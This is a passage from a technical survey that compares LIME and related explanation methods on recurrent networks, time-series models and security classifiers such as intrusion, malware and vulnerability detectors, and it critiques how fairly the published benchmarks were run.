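LIME could help with that audit, but it may not show why a model calls code vulnerable. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) traced the internal computations of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, on 472 samples of C and C++ code. The model mainly recognized safe coding patterns and classified code as vulnerable when it found none. LIME works by switching tokens off, so if the evidence for a flaw is a missing safety check, LIME cannot show it, just as it cannot show a missing Android permission. LIME should therefore explain this model's "safe" predictions better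 than its "vulnerable" ones, which is the reverse of the pattern on Android malware.

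## Recurrent networks on text and time series

LIME explained the recurrent vulnerability detector well, but that network reads only 50 tokens and may depend little on their order. Researchers outside security have tested explanation methods on recurrent networks that have to use the order of their inputs, sometimes on tasks where the correct explanation is known in advance.

### What removing words does to a recurrent network

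An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give the update of the memory as

cₜ = iₜ × zₜ + fₜ × cₜ₋₁

Here cₜ is the memory after step t, and zₜ is the new content computed at that step. The input gate iₜ and the forget gate fₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the new content enters the memory and how much of the old memory is kept. The gates and the new content depend on both the current word and the network's previous output. A word's effect therefore depends on what came before it, but LIME's surrogate gives the word a single weight regardless of context.

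Deletion also shortens the sequence. Suppose one word adds 1 to the memory and is followed by ten filler words, each of which adds nothing and multiplies the memory by 0.9. The memory ends at 0.35. If LIME deletes five of the fillers, it ends at 0.59 and the score goes up, so LIME would give the fillers negative weights. If LIME replaces each deleted word with a placeholder instead, and the forget gate stays at 0.9, the number of steps doesn't change and the fillers correctly get zero weight.

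Placeholders don't make the input any more familiar to the network, though. Other architectures have this problem too, but in a recurrent network it can affect the rest of the sequence, because every later step starts from the memory left by the blanked passage.

### Sampling phrases instead of removing words

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) introduces LIMSSE, a substring-based version of LIME for networks that use word order. LIMSSE takes 3,000 phrases of one to six words from random starting points in the text and gives each phrase alone to the network. It then fits a linear model with one weight for each word position in the text.

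If z is the list of ones and zeros that marks which words are in a phrase, and v is the list of weights, the linear model predicts z · v. Poerner and colleagues tried three loss functions for finding v. One uses only the network's decision:

−Σ [ y log σ(z · v) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z · v)) ]

where y is 1 if the network assigns the phrase to the class being explained and 0 otherwise, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The other two are both squared errors:

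Σ (z · v − p)² and Σ (z · v − s)²

Here p is the probability of the class, and s is its raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities. A remote service may return only probabilities, so the last version can need slightly more access than LIME.

Sampling noise barely affects LIMSSE because a 200-word text contains only 1,185 phrases of one to six words, and 3,000 draws cover about 92% of them. LIME, by contrast, samples from 2²⁰⁰ possible subsets. However, LIMSSE never measures a word's effect within its full sentence.

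### Documents stitched together

For their first test, Poerner and colleagues trained networks to recognise the topic of newsgroup messages and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. They then shuffled the sentences of the test texts and joined them into ten-sentence documents. If the network assigns one of these documents to the electronics group, the strongest evidence for that choice should be in a sentence from an electronics message. An explanation method scores a hit when its top-ranked word comes from a text of the predicted class.

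This avoids asking people which words matter. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in electronics messages. A network may well use it as evidence, but a human annotator did not mark it as relevant.

The recurrent networks were a GRU, an LSTM and a quasi-recurrent version of each. The quasi-recurrent versions mainly use convolutions over short windows and add a simple gated memory. The table shows the share of hits, first on reviews and then on newsgroups. DeepLIFT is a white-box method related to LRP that explains the difference between the network's output for a given input and its output for a blank input.

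| Method | GRU | LSTM | Quasi-GRU | Quasi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE, raw score | 0.94 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.86 |
| LIMSSE, probability | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| LIMSSE, decision only | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| LRP | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.84 |
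| Gradient × input | 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.85 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.72 |
| IG | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.60 | 0.90 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.68 |
| Random word | 0.69 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.22 |

LIMSSE, a close relative of LIME, matched or beat white-box methods on four kinds of recurrent network. With raw scores, it came first or within a point of first in all eight cases, and it did at least as well as LRP on a smaller set of newsgroup messages in which people had marked the relevant words. Poerner and colleagues published these results in January 2018, months before the LEMNA paper claimed that methods like LIME do not support recurrent networks well.

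The test suits LIMSSE, though, because shuffled sentences are unrelated to one another and a short phrase is often enough to reveal a topic or an opinion.

### Finding the subject of a verb

The second test depends on long-range word order. The network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. The verb is singular after "the children in the green house said that the big telescope" but plural after "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope", although both passages end in the same three words. When the network predicts correctly, the explanation should rank the verb's subject highest.

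| Method | GRU | LSTM | Quasi-GRU | Quasi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE, raw score or probability | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LIMSSE, decision only | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Gradient × input | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| IG | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
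| Blanking one word at a time | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Always the last word | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE did no better than always choosing the last word before the verb. In "the link provided by the editor above", the decision-only version picked "editor" instead of "link". This is expected, because a network given only a few words around "editor" has no information about the earlier subject. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that LIMSSE can't find a dependency longer than the phrases it samples. They call it one of the three most effective methods overall, but recommend it only for tasks that can be decided from short phrases.

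LIMSSE's failure comes from its use of phrases, not from its lack of access to the network's internals. Blanking one word at a time also uses only inputs and outputs, and it found the subject about as often as LRP did on the GRU and the LSTM. LIME with placeholders and a very narrow kernel would approach the same calculation, so it might also do well, but the study did not test ordinary LIME. With its usual wide kernel, LIME would learn mostly from sentences that had lost many words, and often the subject or the structure that identifies it.

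The best amount of text to delete at once also depends on the task. For the LSTM on newsgroups, deleting seven neighbouring words at a time instead of one raised the share of hits from 0.54 to 0.77. On verbs, the same change lowered it from 0.79 to 0.66. Several words usually indicate a topic, so deleting one changes little. But a verb has only one subject, and deleting six neighbouring words along with it makes it harder to tell which word mattered.

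This supports the argument in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) that what counts as the surroundings of a sequence depends on the application, so an explanation method should not define it generically. With their method, LEXR, the user specifies a region of inputs and gets a temporal logic formula describing the network's behaviour there. Such a formula can express order, for example that b immediately follows every a, which a list of word weights cannot do. LEXR works for networks that accept or reject sequences of discrete symbols.

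### Ordinary LIME on LSTM classifiers

Atanasova and colleagues ran ordinary LIME on a recurrent network, an LSTM, in their comparison of text classifiers. Each score is an average of the same five properties as for the CNN and BERT. The last row gives the LSTM's own F1 score on each task.

| | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
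| Best gradient method | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Random scores | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| F1 of the LSTM | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Recurrence does not seem to have hurt LIME much on short texts. LIME scored higher for the LSTM than for the CNN on sentence pairs (0.76 against 0.57) and slightly lower on tweets (0.63 against 0.68).

On the much longer film reviews, LIME did worse than random scores. The LSTM classified these reviews poorly, which makes its explanations hard to judge, but Shapley value sampling still reached 0.61 on the same network. The length of the reviews is a more likely cause of LIME's poor result than recurrence, because LIME was also mediocre on the CNN, which classified the reviews much better.

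Chen and Ji (2019), in *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*, also report LIME results for an LSTM and a CNN. They used a dictionary of sentiment scores to check whether the overall sentiment of the words LIME selected matched the prediction. Words with no sentiment also counted as a match if the prediction was wrong. The match rates for the LSTM and the CNN were 0.64 and 0.65 on one set of film-review sentences, 0.64 and 0.63 on another, and 0.78 and 0.76 on full reviews. LIME's explanations of the LSTM thus look as sensible to a reader as its explanations of the CNN, but this doesn't test whether the LSTM actually used those words.

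### Arithmetic with a known answer

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) uses a task whose correct explanation is known. Each step of a sequence contains one random number, and two of the steps hold theirs in a special slot. An LSTM with a single hidden unit learns either to add these two numbers or to subtract the later one from the earlier one. A faithful explanation should assign all the relevance to those two steps. The paper explicitly excludes LIME because it considers only methods that work without sampling or fitting. The tested method most similar to LIME is occlusion, which sets one step at a time to zero.

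| Method | Relevance on the right steps, addition | Relevance on the right steps, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% |
| Gradient × input | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| LRP, no relevance to gates | 99.95% | 99.3% |
| LRP, relevance shared with gates in proportion | 18.1% | 15.0% |

Addition does not depend on order, and occlusion handled it almost perfectly. On subtraction, occlusion put three quarters of the relevance on steps that don't matter. Arras and colleagues suggest that removing a relevant number disrupts the network because every training sequence had two and now only one is left. Blanking an irrelevant step also creates an input unlike the training data, a step with no number, which may be why the irrelevant steps received so much relevance.

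The correct answer is the first number minus the second, which is linear, so a linear surrogate could represent it exactly. If LIME failed on this task, the reason would be that the network behaves strangely on the perturbed samples. LIME probably worsens this problem by blanking many steps at once. The LRP results also show that white-box access does not guarantee a good explanation of a recurrent network, because changing the rule for the gates made a nearly perfect explanation useless.

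In a second experiment, Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from film-review sentences and measured how far an LSTM's accuracy fell. They set the fall produced by occlusion's ranking at 100%, because occlusion, much like the test, removes words and tracks the change in the prediction. On this scale LRP reached 97% and gradient × input 66%. No method beat occlusion, although it had failed the subtraction task, where the truth is known. Removal tests favour methods that work by removal. LIME's good scores on the recurrent vulnerability detectors come from such tests, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear.

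### Which measurement mattered, and when

*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) included LIME in tests where the correct explanation was known. The tests used recurrent networks trained on simulated time series with three features. In the spike data, the correct output changes to 1 at the first spike in one particular feature, so the explanation should single out that observation. In the state data, a hidden state determines which feature controls the output, and the explanation should single out the controlling feature at the moment the state changes.

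The paper that introduces FIT reports two measures. AUROC is the probability that an important observation ranks above an unimportant one, so chance is 0.5. AUPRC is higher when fewer unimportant observations appear near the top of the ranking. FIT scores each new observation by how much of the change in the model's prediction it explains.

| Method | Spike, AUROC | Spike, AUPRC | State, AUROC | State, AUPRC |
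|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.926 | 0.010 | 0.482 | 0.027 |
| IG | 0.926 | 0.671 | 0.565 | 0.041 |
| Occlusion, uniform random values | 0.943 | 0.894 | 0.538 | 0.023 |
| Occlusion, values from the data | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.554 | 0.025 |
| FIT | 0.968 | 0.866 | 0.798 | 0.171 |

LIME's high AUROC on the spike data is misleading. Each series contains 240 observations, so if the correct one outranks 93% of the others, about 17 still rank above it. Tonekaboni and colleagues say that LIME misses the spikes because they are rare. LIME's default settings for tabular data would also produce this kind of error. They put a spike in the same bin as the highest quarter of ordinary values and then redraw the value from that bin, so most perturbed samples meant to keep the spike would not contain one.

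The state data are weaker evidence against LIME, because every method except FIT scored close to chance and the definition of a correct explanation is debatable. The simulated output depends on the controlling feature's value at every step, but only the moment of change counts as important, so an explanation that correctly named the current value at another step would lose points.

Tonekaboni and colleagues note that LIME isn't designed to assign importance over time, so they ran it separately at every time step. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) also uses synthetic models with known time windows and known dependence on order. However, it averages LIME's scores over the time steps, so it can test whether LIME identifies the right features but not whether it identifies when they matter.

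On real hospital records, LIME did much better. A recurrent network predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours, and the researchers replaced the 50 observations that each method ranked highest for each selected patient with the preceding measurements. The network's AUROC fell by 0.133 with FIT's ranking, 0.087 with LIME's and 0.056 with IG's. For a model that predicts treatments such as ventilation, LIME's ranking produced the largest drop on one of the two removal tests, though by less than the margin of error.

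### Choosing segments and replacement values

A time series has no words, only measurements that rarely mean much individually and are usually too numerous for LIME to rank. *Motif-guided Time Series Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) cites an earlier comparison in which LIME did poorly for this reason, while SHAP and gradient-style methods were more robust. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020) avoids this problem by applying LIME to features extracted from the series, but the explanation may then no longer show when something happened.

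Most adaptations instead group neighbouring time points into segments, much as superpixels group pixels. According to *Using a Local Surrogate Model to Interpret Temporal Shifts* (2024), the early method LEFTIST used segments of equal length, and the later LIMESegment chooses segments based on the frequencies in the signal but handles only one variable. Knab and colleagues list an audio variant that can also switch off frequency bands.

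*TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the segmentation matters. It explained the road traffic forecasts of an LSTM that reads 72 time steps, then set the top-ranked time points to zero. The score is the resulting change in forecast error divided by the change after altering random points, so a value below 1 is worse than picking points at random.

| How the segments are chosen | Score |
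|---|---|
| Exponentially growing length | 0.62 |
| Similar distance to the nearest matching pattern, highest bin | 2.68 |
| Similar distance to the nearest matching pattern, lowest bin | 7.38 |
| Values in the same range (SAX) | 7.34 |
| Abrupt change in the distance to the nearest matching pattern | 9.29 |

With the same network and data, changing the segmentation took LIME's explanation from worse than random to more than nine times as effective as random. The exponential scheme puts at least the last 40 steps into a single segment, so LIME can't separate their effects, even though recent steps often matter most in a forecast. Schlegel and colleagues found that segments of equal length worked well on series of 24 steps. They call these results preliminary, and a ratio like the ninefold one can be large simply because random changes have little effect. Still, a study that tried only one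 segmentation could have reached a very different conclusion about LIME depending on which one it used.

What replaces a switched-off segment matters too. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, list five options: zeros, ones, the segment's own mean, and random noise from a uniform or a normal distribution. Their inputs come from aircraft engines, with 20 series of 160 time steps each. One of their two segmentations minimises

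Σ (value − mean of its segment)²

summed over all time points. This makes each segment as flat as possible, which is a reasonable idea until someone combines it with replacement by the segment's mean. Suppose a temperature stays at 20 degrees for the first half of a series and at 80 for the second. The method finds these two segments, the replacement leaves both exactly as they were, and LIME reports that neither matters. Zeros would reveal an effect, but a reading of zero degrees is a measurement in its own right and may mean something to the network. The network in this study was a CNN, so its finding that the white-box method Grad-CAM was the most robust says nothing about recurrence.

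The survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) describes two other ways to replace a segment, either with one from another series in the dataset or with one from a generative model. Both should give the network more realistic inputs. The survey also covers dynamic time warping, a distance measure that ignores shifts in time. With Euclidean distance, a copy of a heartbeat that starts slightly late can be far from the original, so LIME would give it too little weight.

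### Grouping the distant past

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks and is one of the few studies to involve both recurrence and security. It tests the method on a GRU that detects bank account takeovers from a customer's history of logins, transactions and changes to account settings. TimeSHAP masks an event by replacing its features with their averages over the training data.

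The histories average 182 events, far too many for reliable estimates. TimeSHAP therefore splits each history into an older and a newer part and calculates each part's exact Shapley value, which takes only four queries. It moves the split back in time until the older part's value falls below a tolerance, then treats the older events as one component. Bento and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 flagged histories, using up to 32,000 samples for each. Spread is the standard deviation over ten runs divided by the mean.

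| Tolerance | Median number of components | Histories short enough for exact values | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 138.5 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

Without grouping, the estimates varied by more than their average size, even with 32,000 samples. Grouping reduced this spread considerably, but at 0.68 it is still large. Grouping can also hide two old events with strong but opposite effects, because those effects would cancel out.

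The explanations did show how the network uses past events. The most recent event accounted for only 41% of the score on average. In one case, the current transaction contributed only 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and a transaction followed that change, a sequence that fraud analysts know well from stolen accounts. TimeSHAP also gave high relevance to customers' age, and a later audit found that the false alarm rate differed for older customers.

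Bento and colleagues did not compare TimeSHAP with LIME or test TimeSHAP's fidelity by removing events, so this is evidence that the explanations are useful, not that they are accurate. LIME could use the same grouping step, which doesn't depend on Shapley values for the remaining events.

### Mamba and xLSTM

Newer recurrent designs have revived the idea of carrying a memory through a sequence. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer for long inputs, is a state-space model. Its basic equations are

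h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), y(t) = C · h(t)

where x is the input, h is the memory, h′ is the memory's rate of change and y is the output. Mamba is "selective", which means that some of these parameters depend on the current input, much as an LSTM's gates do.

No one seems to have published a test of LIME on Mamba. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) found few studies that examine explanations of Mamba in depth, and the ones it describes use white-box methods. One rewrites a Mamba layer as a hidden form of attention, and another changes LRP's rules to handle Mamba's gating, activation function and selective memory. It is unclear whether anyone has tested LIME on xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM.

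LIME would run on either design without changes, which is an advantage over LRP. But a Mamba model still updates its memory in order, so deleting words could disturb it as it does an LSTM. Mamba is also meant for long inputs, where LIME has done worst on both recurrent and other networks.

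## Network intrusion detection, and LIME as a comparison method in 2026

Intrusion detectors watch network traffic for attacks. Some are recurrent networks, so the 2018 doubts about how well LIME explains security classifiers and recurrent networks both apply to them. Researchers have also used intrusion data in several recent comparisons between LIME and newer methods.

### What a detector sees and what an analyst needs

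A typical detector receives a list of features for each flow (an exchange between two machines), such as packet and byte counts, duration and TCP flags. One packet that asks to open a connection is harmless, but thousands from one host are an attack, so many detectors also use earlier traffic. Kitsune uses 115 statistics computed over five time windows. ODDS, an LSTM that detects bots, takes 30 web requests with five features each.

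An analyst who gets an alert wants to know, in time to act, which few features caused it. A colleague who repeats the analysis should get the same answer. Mistakes can do harm, especially if software acts on the explanation directly. *xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) turns explanations into firewall rules. In its example, the explanation identifies TCP, a connection request and one network address, and the resulting rule blocks that address for 600 seconds. If the explanation identified the wrong address, the rule would block a harmless machine.

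### Detectors that use earlier traffic

Wei and colleagues argue that LIME explains such detectors badly because it perturbs only the current input and treats features as independent. Their method, xNIDS, first finds out how much history matters. It starts with a guess at the number of earlier inputs, doubles it if the detector's score differs from the original by 0.01 or more, and halves it otherwise. It then draws perturbed samples around these inputs, with more of them around the recent ones, and fits a linear surrogate that minimises

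(1/2n) Σ (y − g(z))² + (1 − α)λ Σ √p_q ‖β_q‖₂ + αλ Σ |βⱼ|

Here n is the number of samples, y is the detector's score, g(z) is the surrogate's prediction, and β_q is the list of coefficients for a group of p_q related features, such as the TCP fields. The first penalty can remove a whole group, and the second can remove single features. With α = 0.05, most of the penalty applies to groups.

They compared xNIDS with five other methods on four detectors. The table shows the area under the descriptive accuracy curve, where lower is better.

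| Detector | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA | IG | LRP | xNIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune (autoencoders) | 0.509 | 0.643 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.409 | 0.316 |
| AE-IDS (autoencoder) | 0.521 | 0.593 | 0.748 | 0.623 | 0.438 | 0.331 |
| ODDS (LSTM) | 0.531 | 0.578 | 0.856 | 0.618 | 0.427 | 0.325 |
| RNN-IDS (RNN) | 0.770 | 0.593 | 0.525 | 0.690 | 0.507 | 0.430 |

LIME beat SHAP, LEMNA and IG on three of the four detectors but came last on the fourth, RNN-IDS. That failure is interesting because RNN-IDS can be compared with AE-IDS, which uses the same dataset, NSL-KDD, but isn't recurrent. The LEMNA experiments had no such comparison. LIME's area was 0.249 higher on the recurrent network than on the autoencoder, while the areas for IG, LRP and xNIDS rose by 0.1 or less. LEMNA did much better on the recurrent network than on the autoencoder, as its inventors would have predicted.

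But on ODDS, the other recurrent detector, LIME did nearly as well as on the autoencoders, and LEMNA did worst of all. Recurrence alone therefore can't explain LIME's result on RNN-IDS, though it may have contributed.

LIME can perturb any input it receives, and the inputs to Kitsune and ODDS already contain earlier traffic, which weakens the argument about history too. Still, Wei and colleagues found that for 26% to 36% of the attack samples, the current input alone held too little information for a usable explanation. Anyone who runs LIME on such a detector should therefore include the history among the components it perturbs.

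Benign traffic causes the same problem as benign Android apps. Setting features to zero made only 3% to 8% of benign samples look like attacks, while copying values from the nearest attack raised this to between 22% and 28%. Wei and colleagues used such copied values when they sampled around benign traffic, but they don't say whether LIME's samples also had them.

LIME's explanations were also less repeatable. Its stability ranged from 0.424 to 0.640, compared with 0.807 to 0.914 for xNIDS.

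### XSEC on five security tasks

Shreekumar and colleagues took a different approach in August 2026. Their XSEC is a classifier that produces its own explanations. During training it learns ten prototypes per class, each with a mask that selects a few features. To classify an input, XSEC applies each mask, converts the selected features into a vector, and measures how close that vector is to the prototype. The explanation is

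w = Σ sᵢ mᵢ

where the sum runs over the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class (three worked best), mᵢ is a prototype's mask, and sᵢ is its similarity score.

The five tasks were recognising malicious PDF files, phishing websites and malicious network flows, naming the family of a Windows malware sample, and naming the type of a network attack. Each input was a single list of at least 38 features. The attack-type task used an LSTM, but its inputs were also feature lists, so the study provides evidence about security data but hardly any about recurrence.

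XSEC averaged 97.33% accuracy, not far below ordinary networks. The difference is clearer in false alarms. XSEC wrongly flagged 0.70% of harmless PDF files and 7.1% of legitimate websites, while an MLP flagged 0.10% and 3.8%.

Shreekumar and colleagues measured fidelity with the three LEMNA tests, which keep, transplant or disrupt the top-ranked features. They show the results only as curves, and report that XSEC consistently beat LIME and SHAP but that occlusion did best in the test that disrupts the top features. Occlusion is also a black-box method, which blanks one feature at a time. It needs only 39 altered inputs for a network flow and gives the same answer on every run. For short feature lists, it is a serious alternative to LIME.

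The next table gives sparsity (higher is sparser), followed by the seconds needed to explain the whole test set. LEMNA could not handle the two tasks with more than two classes.

| Method | PDF files | Phishing | Network flows | Windows malware | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.785 / 194 | 0.704 / 18 | 0.741 / 40 | 0.761 / 357 | 0.809 / 28 |
| SHAP | 0.942 / 402 | 0.901 / 43 | 0.886 / 294 | 0.912 / 1,872 | 0.874 / 171 |
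| LEMNA | 0.970 / 2,297 | 0.935 / 517 | 0.893 / 1,061 | – | – |
| IG | 0.904 / 11 | 0.877 / 11 | 0.883 / 28 | 0.892 / 21 | 0.891 / 13 |
| Occlusion | 0.841 / 75 | 0.770 / 20 | 0.796 / 42 | 0.813 / 112 | 0.911 / 54 |
| XSEC | 0.909 / 3 | 0.793 / 1 | 0.819 / 5 | 0.849 / 7 | 0.798 / 5 |

LIME gave the least sparse explanations on the first four tasks, though its explanations were slightly sparser than XSEC's on attack types. It was also 5 to 58 times slower than XSEC, but the delay per alert is small. The test set for network flows contained about 4,000 flows, so LIME took about 0.01 seconds for each. It took about 0.1 seconds for each PDF file. An analyst would not notice either delay, but the delays would add up in a system that explained every flow on a busy network.

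Stability is the bigger problem. Shreekumar and colleagues ran each method with two random seeds and measured the overlap between the two top-ten lists. The last row gives the overlap expected between two random lists.

| | PDF files | Phishing | Network flows | Windows malware | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.116 | 0.559 | 0.419 | 0.192 | 0.560 |
| SHAP | 0.170 | 0.771 | 0.532 | 0.229 | 0.586 |
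| LEMNA | 0.381 | 0.704 | 0.740 | – | – |
| Random lists | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.10 | at most 0.26 |

On PDF files, two runs of LIME agreed on just over one feature in ten, which is close to chance. Warnecke and colleagues had measured an agreement of 0.446 for the same kind of classifier, with 135 features and only 500 samples. Standardised features and a different network may explain part of the gap, but a fourfold difference suggests that LIME's settings matter too. The later paper doesn't state how many samples LIME used.

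Such instability can also arise when LIME gives every feature a weight near zero, because their ranking then depends largely on sampling noise. Nadeem and colleagues found that LIME gave very low weights to all features for almost all network flows in their tests.

XSEC scores a perfect 1.0 on stability, as do IG, occlusion and every other method without random sampling. XSEC's explanations also vary little from one flow to another, because the masks are fixed after training and every explanation of a given class combines a few of the same ten. The paper lists the top five features for two flows that XSEC classified as benign, one correctly and one wrongly, and four of the five are the same. An analyst may learn more about the class than about the particular flow from such a list.

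### When a rival's inventors run the comparison

The fidelity tests compare XSEC and LIME fairly only if both methods explain the same network. XSEC explains only itself, and the paper doesn't specify which network LIME explained in the main tests, though in a case study it was an MLP.

This matters because the network can affect the score. XSEC's training penalises masks that select many features, so its predictions should often stay the same when all other features are randomised. An MLP may rely on many features, so even a perfect list of ten could fail the same test. LIME also works on XSEC, and comparing LIME's explanations of XSEC with XSEC's own would remove this problem.

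The case study has the same weakness. In the network data, a field called minimum time-to-live is usually 31 for benign flows and often higher for attacks. XSEC ranked this field among its top three features for one benign and one malicious flow, while LIME ranked it 10th and 31st. Shreekumar and colleagues count this in XSEC's favour, but LIME was explaining an MLP that may have relied on other features, even if this one separates the classes in the data.

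Settings are a second source of unfairness. Researchers know their own method well and have a reason to tune it, while the comparison method often keeps a default setting or one from an earlier paper. Guo and colleagues gave LIME 500 samples in 2018, and Wei and colleagues used the same number in 2023. Wei and colleagues tuned their own method, xNIDS, with a grid search on the training data but describe no such search for LIME. Shreekumar and colleagues chose the final version of XSEC partly for its fidelity and sparsity on validation data, two of the properties on which they then compared it with LIME. However, they released their code and the comparison methods' settings, so others can check them.

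LEMNA was treated similarly when it became a comparison method. Wei and colleagues kept its fused-lasso limit at 0.0001, which forces neighbouring features to have nearly equal coefficients, although they point out that neighbouring features in network data can be mutually exclusive, as the TCP and UDP fields are. LEMNA had clearly outperformed the other methods in its own paper, but it came last on three of their four detectors. Three years later, xNIDS, the method Wei and colleagues had introduced, also did worse as a comparison method. They had reported that most explanations took under 0.6 seconds, but in the XSEC experiments xNIDS took about 7,200 seconds for 4,000 flows, or 1.8 seconds each, and was the slowest method on that task. Wei and colleagues used a computing cluster and Shreekumar and colleagues a laptop, which may explain much of the difference in speed.

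The new methods may still be better than LIME. The gap between LIME and xNIDS is large on all four detectors, and more samples alone might not close it. But a fair comparison would tune LIME's sample count, kernel width and feature encoding on validation data, as the inventors tune their own method. It would plot LIME's results against the number of samples or the time used, to show whether they were still improving. It would also include occlusion and a random ranking, and use the same network for every method.

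### A study that uses LIME instead of competing with it

In *UNAD+*, Alzubi and Stahl (2026) use LIME as part of their own system, so they had no reason to make it look bad. The system looks for attacks of unknown types. A hundred anomaly detectors trained on benign traffic flag suspicious flows, and a random forest then corrects many of their mistakes. On one dataset, this second stage cut the false-positive rate from 11.34% to 0.18%. LIME explains the random forest's decisions to the analyst. They chose it because it suits tabular data, works with any model and, in their view, takes less computation than SHAP.

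They judged LIME's stability by inspecting representative cases and found the explanations "broadly consistent", but gave no number. One of their datasets was NSL-KDD, on which Shreekumar and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.560. Both descriptions could be accurate. The models differ, and two lists that share only five or six of ten features may still agree on the top two or three, which are the ones a person notices. Someone inspecting the lists would easily miss differences further down.

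The study's reported fidelity of above 99% is for a decision tree trained to imitate the random forest across the whole dataset, not for LIME. The study did not test whether removing LIME's top features changed the random forest's output. Alzubi and Stahl relied on plausibility instead. For attacks, LIME highlighted traffic features that an analyst would recognise as relevant, such as packet lengths and the number of bytes the destination sent back. LIME also gave readable explanations for attacks that the system had wrongly classified as benign. These explanations help with debugging, but they also mean that a sensible-looking explanation is not evidence of a correct prediction.

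For this model, TreeSHAP was an alternative without sampling noise. It calculates Shapley values directly from the structure of decision trees. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) timed it on traffic from a test network of 105 internet-connected devices. Explaining 5,000 flows took 701 seconds for a random forest, or only 0.14 seconds per flow, and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, another tree-based model. Tolay did not test LIME, so the study doesn't show which method is faster on a random forest.

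### Benchmarks without a new method to promote

Tolay also lists five earlier studies that explained intrusion detectors with SHAP, LIME or both. Only one, *E-XAI* (Arreche, 2024), explicitly evaluated how much computation the explanations required, and only two evaluated the explanations' stability. *E-XAI* tested LIME and SHAP on six criteria much like those of Warnecke and colleagues, and concluded that both needed improvement on all six before production use.

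In a more detailed test, *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM on real alerts from the security centre of Tallinn University of Technology. The LSTM sorts groups of alerts into important and irrelevant, and was right in 99.6% of the test cases. The researchers then used four methods to explain 2,000 of the LSTM's predictions.

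Their main measure of fidelity replaces a random set B of features with reference values and calculates the correlation

corr( Σ rᵢ over B, f(x) − f(x with B replaced) )

It is high if the relevance scores of the replaced features add up to roughly the actual change in the output. Sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation among similar inputs. Entropy is higher when relevance is spread over more features. The last column compares the top-ranked features with five that the centre's analysts had named as important.

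| Method | Correlation | Sensitivity | Entropy | Share of analysts' features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 3.03 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.47 | 0.47 |
| IG | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.17 | 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 2.26 | 0.68 |

LIME came second on correlation and on agreement with the analysts, and last on the other two measures. With natural logarithms, its entropy equals that of credit spread evenly over about 21 features, compared with about 10 for DeepLIFT. Some of LIME's sensitivity is probably sampling noise.

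LIME did much better than IG here, although the two performed equally on the vulnerability detector. The gap between IG and DeepLIFT is suspicious because both compare the input with a reference. The choice of reference or some other setting may have hurt IG. A method can be poorly configured even in a comparison that isn't meant to promote a competing method.

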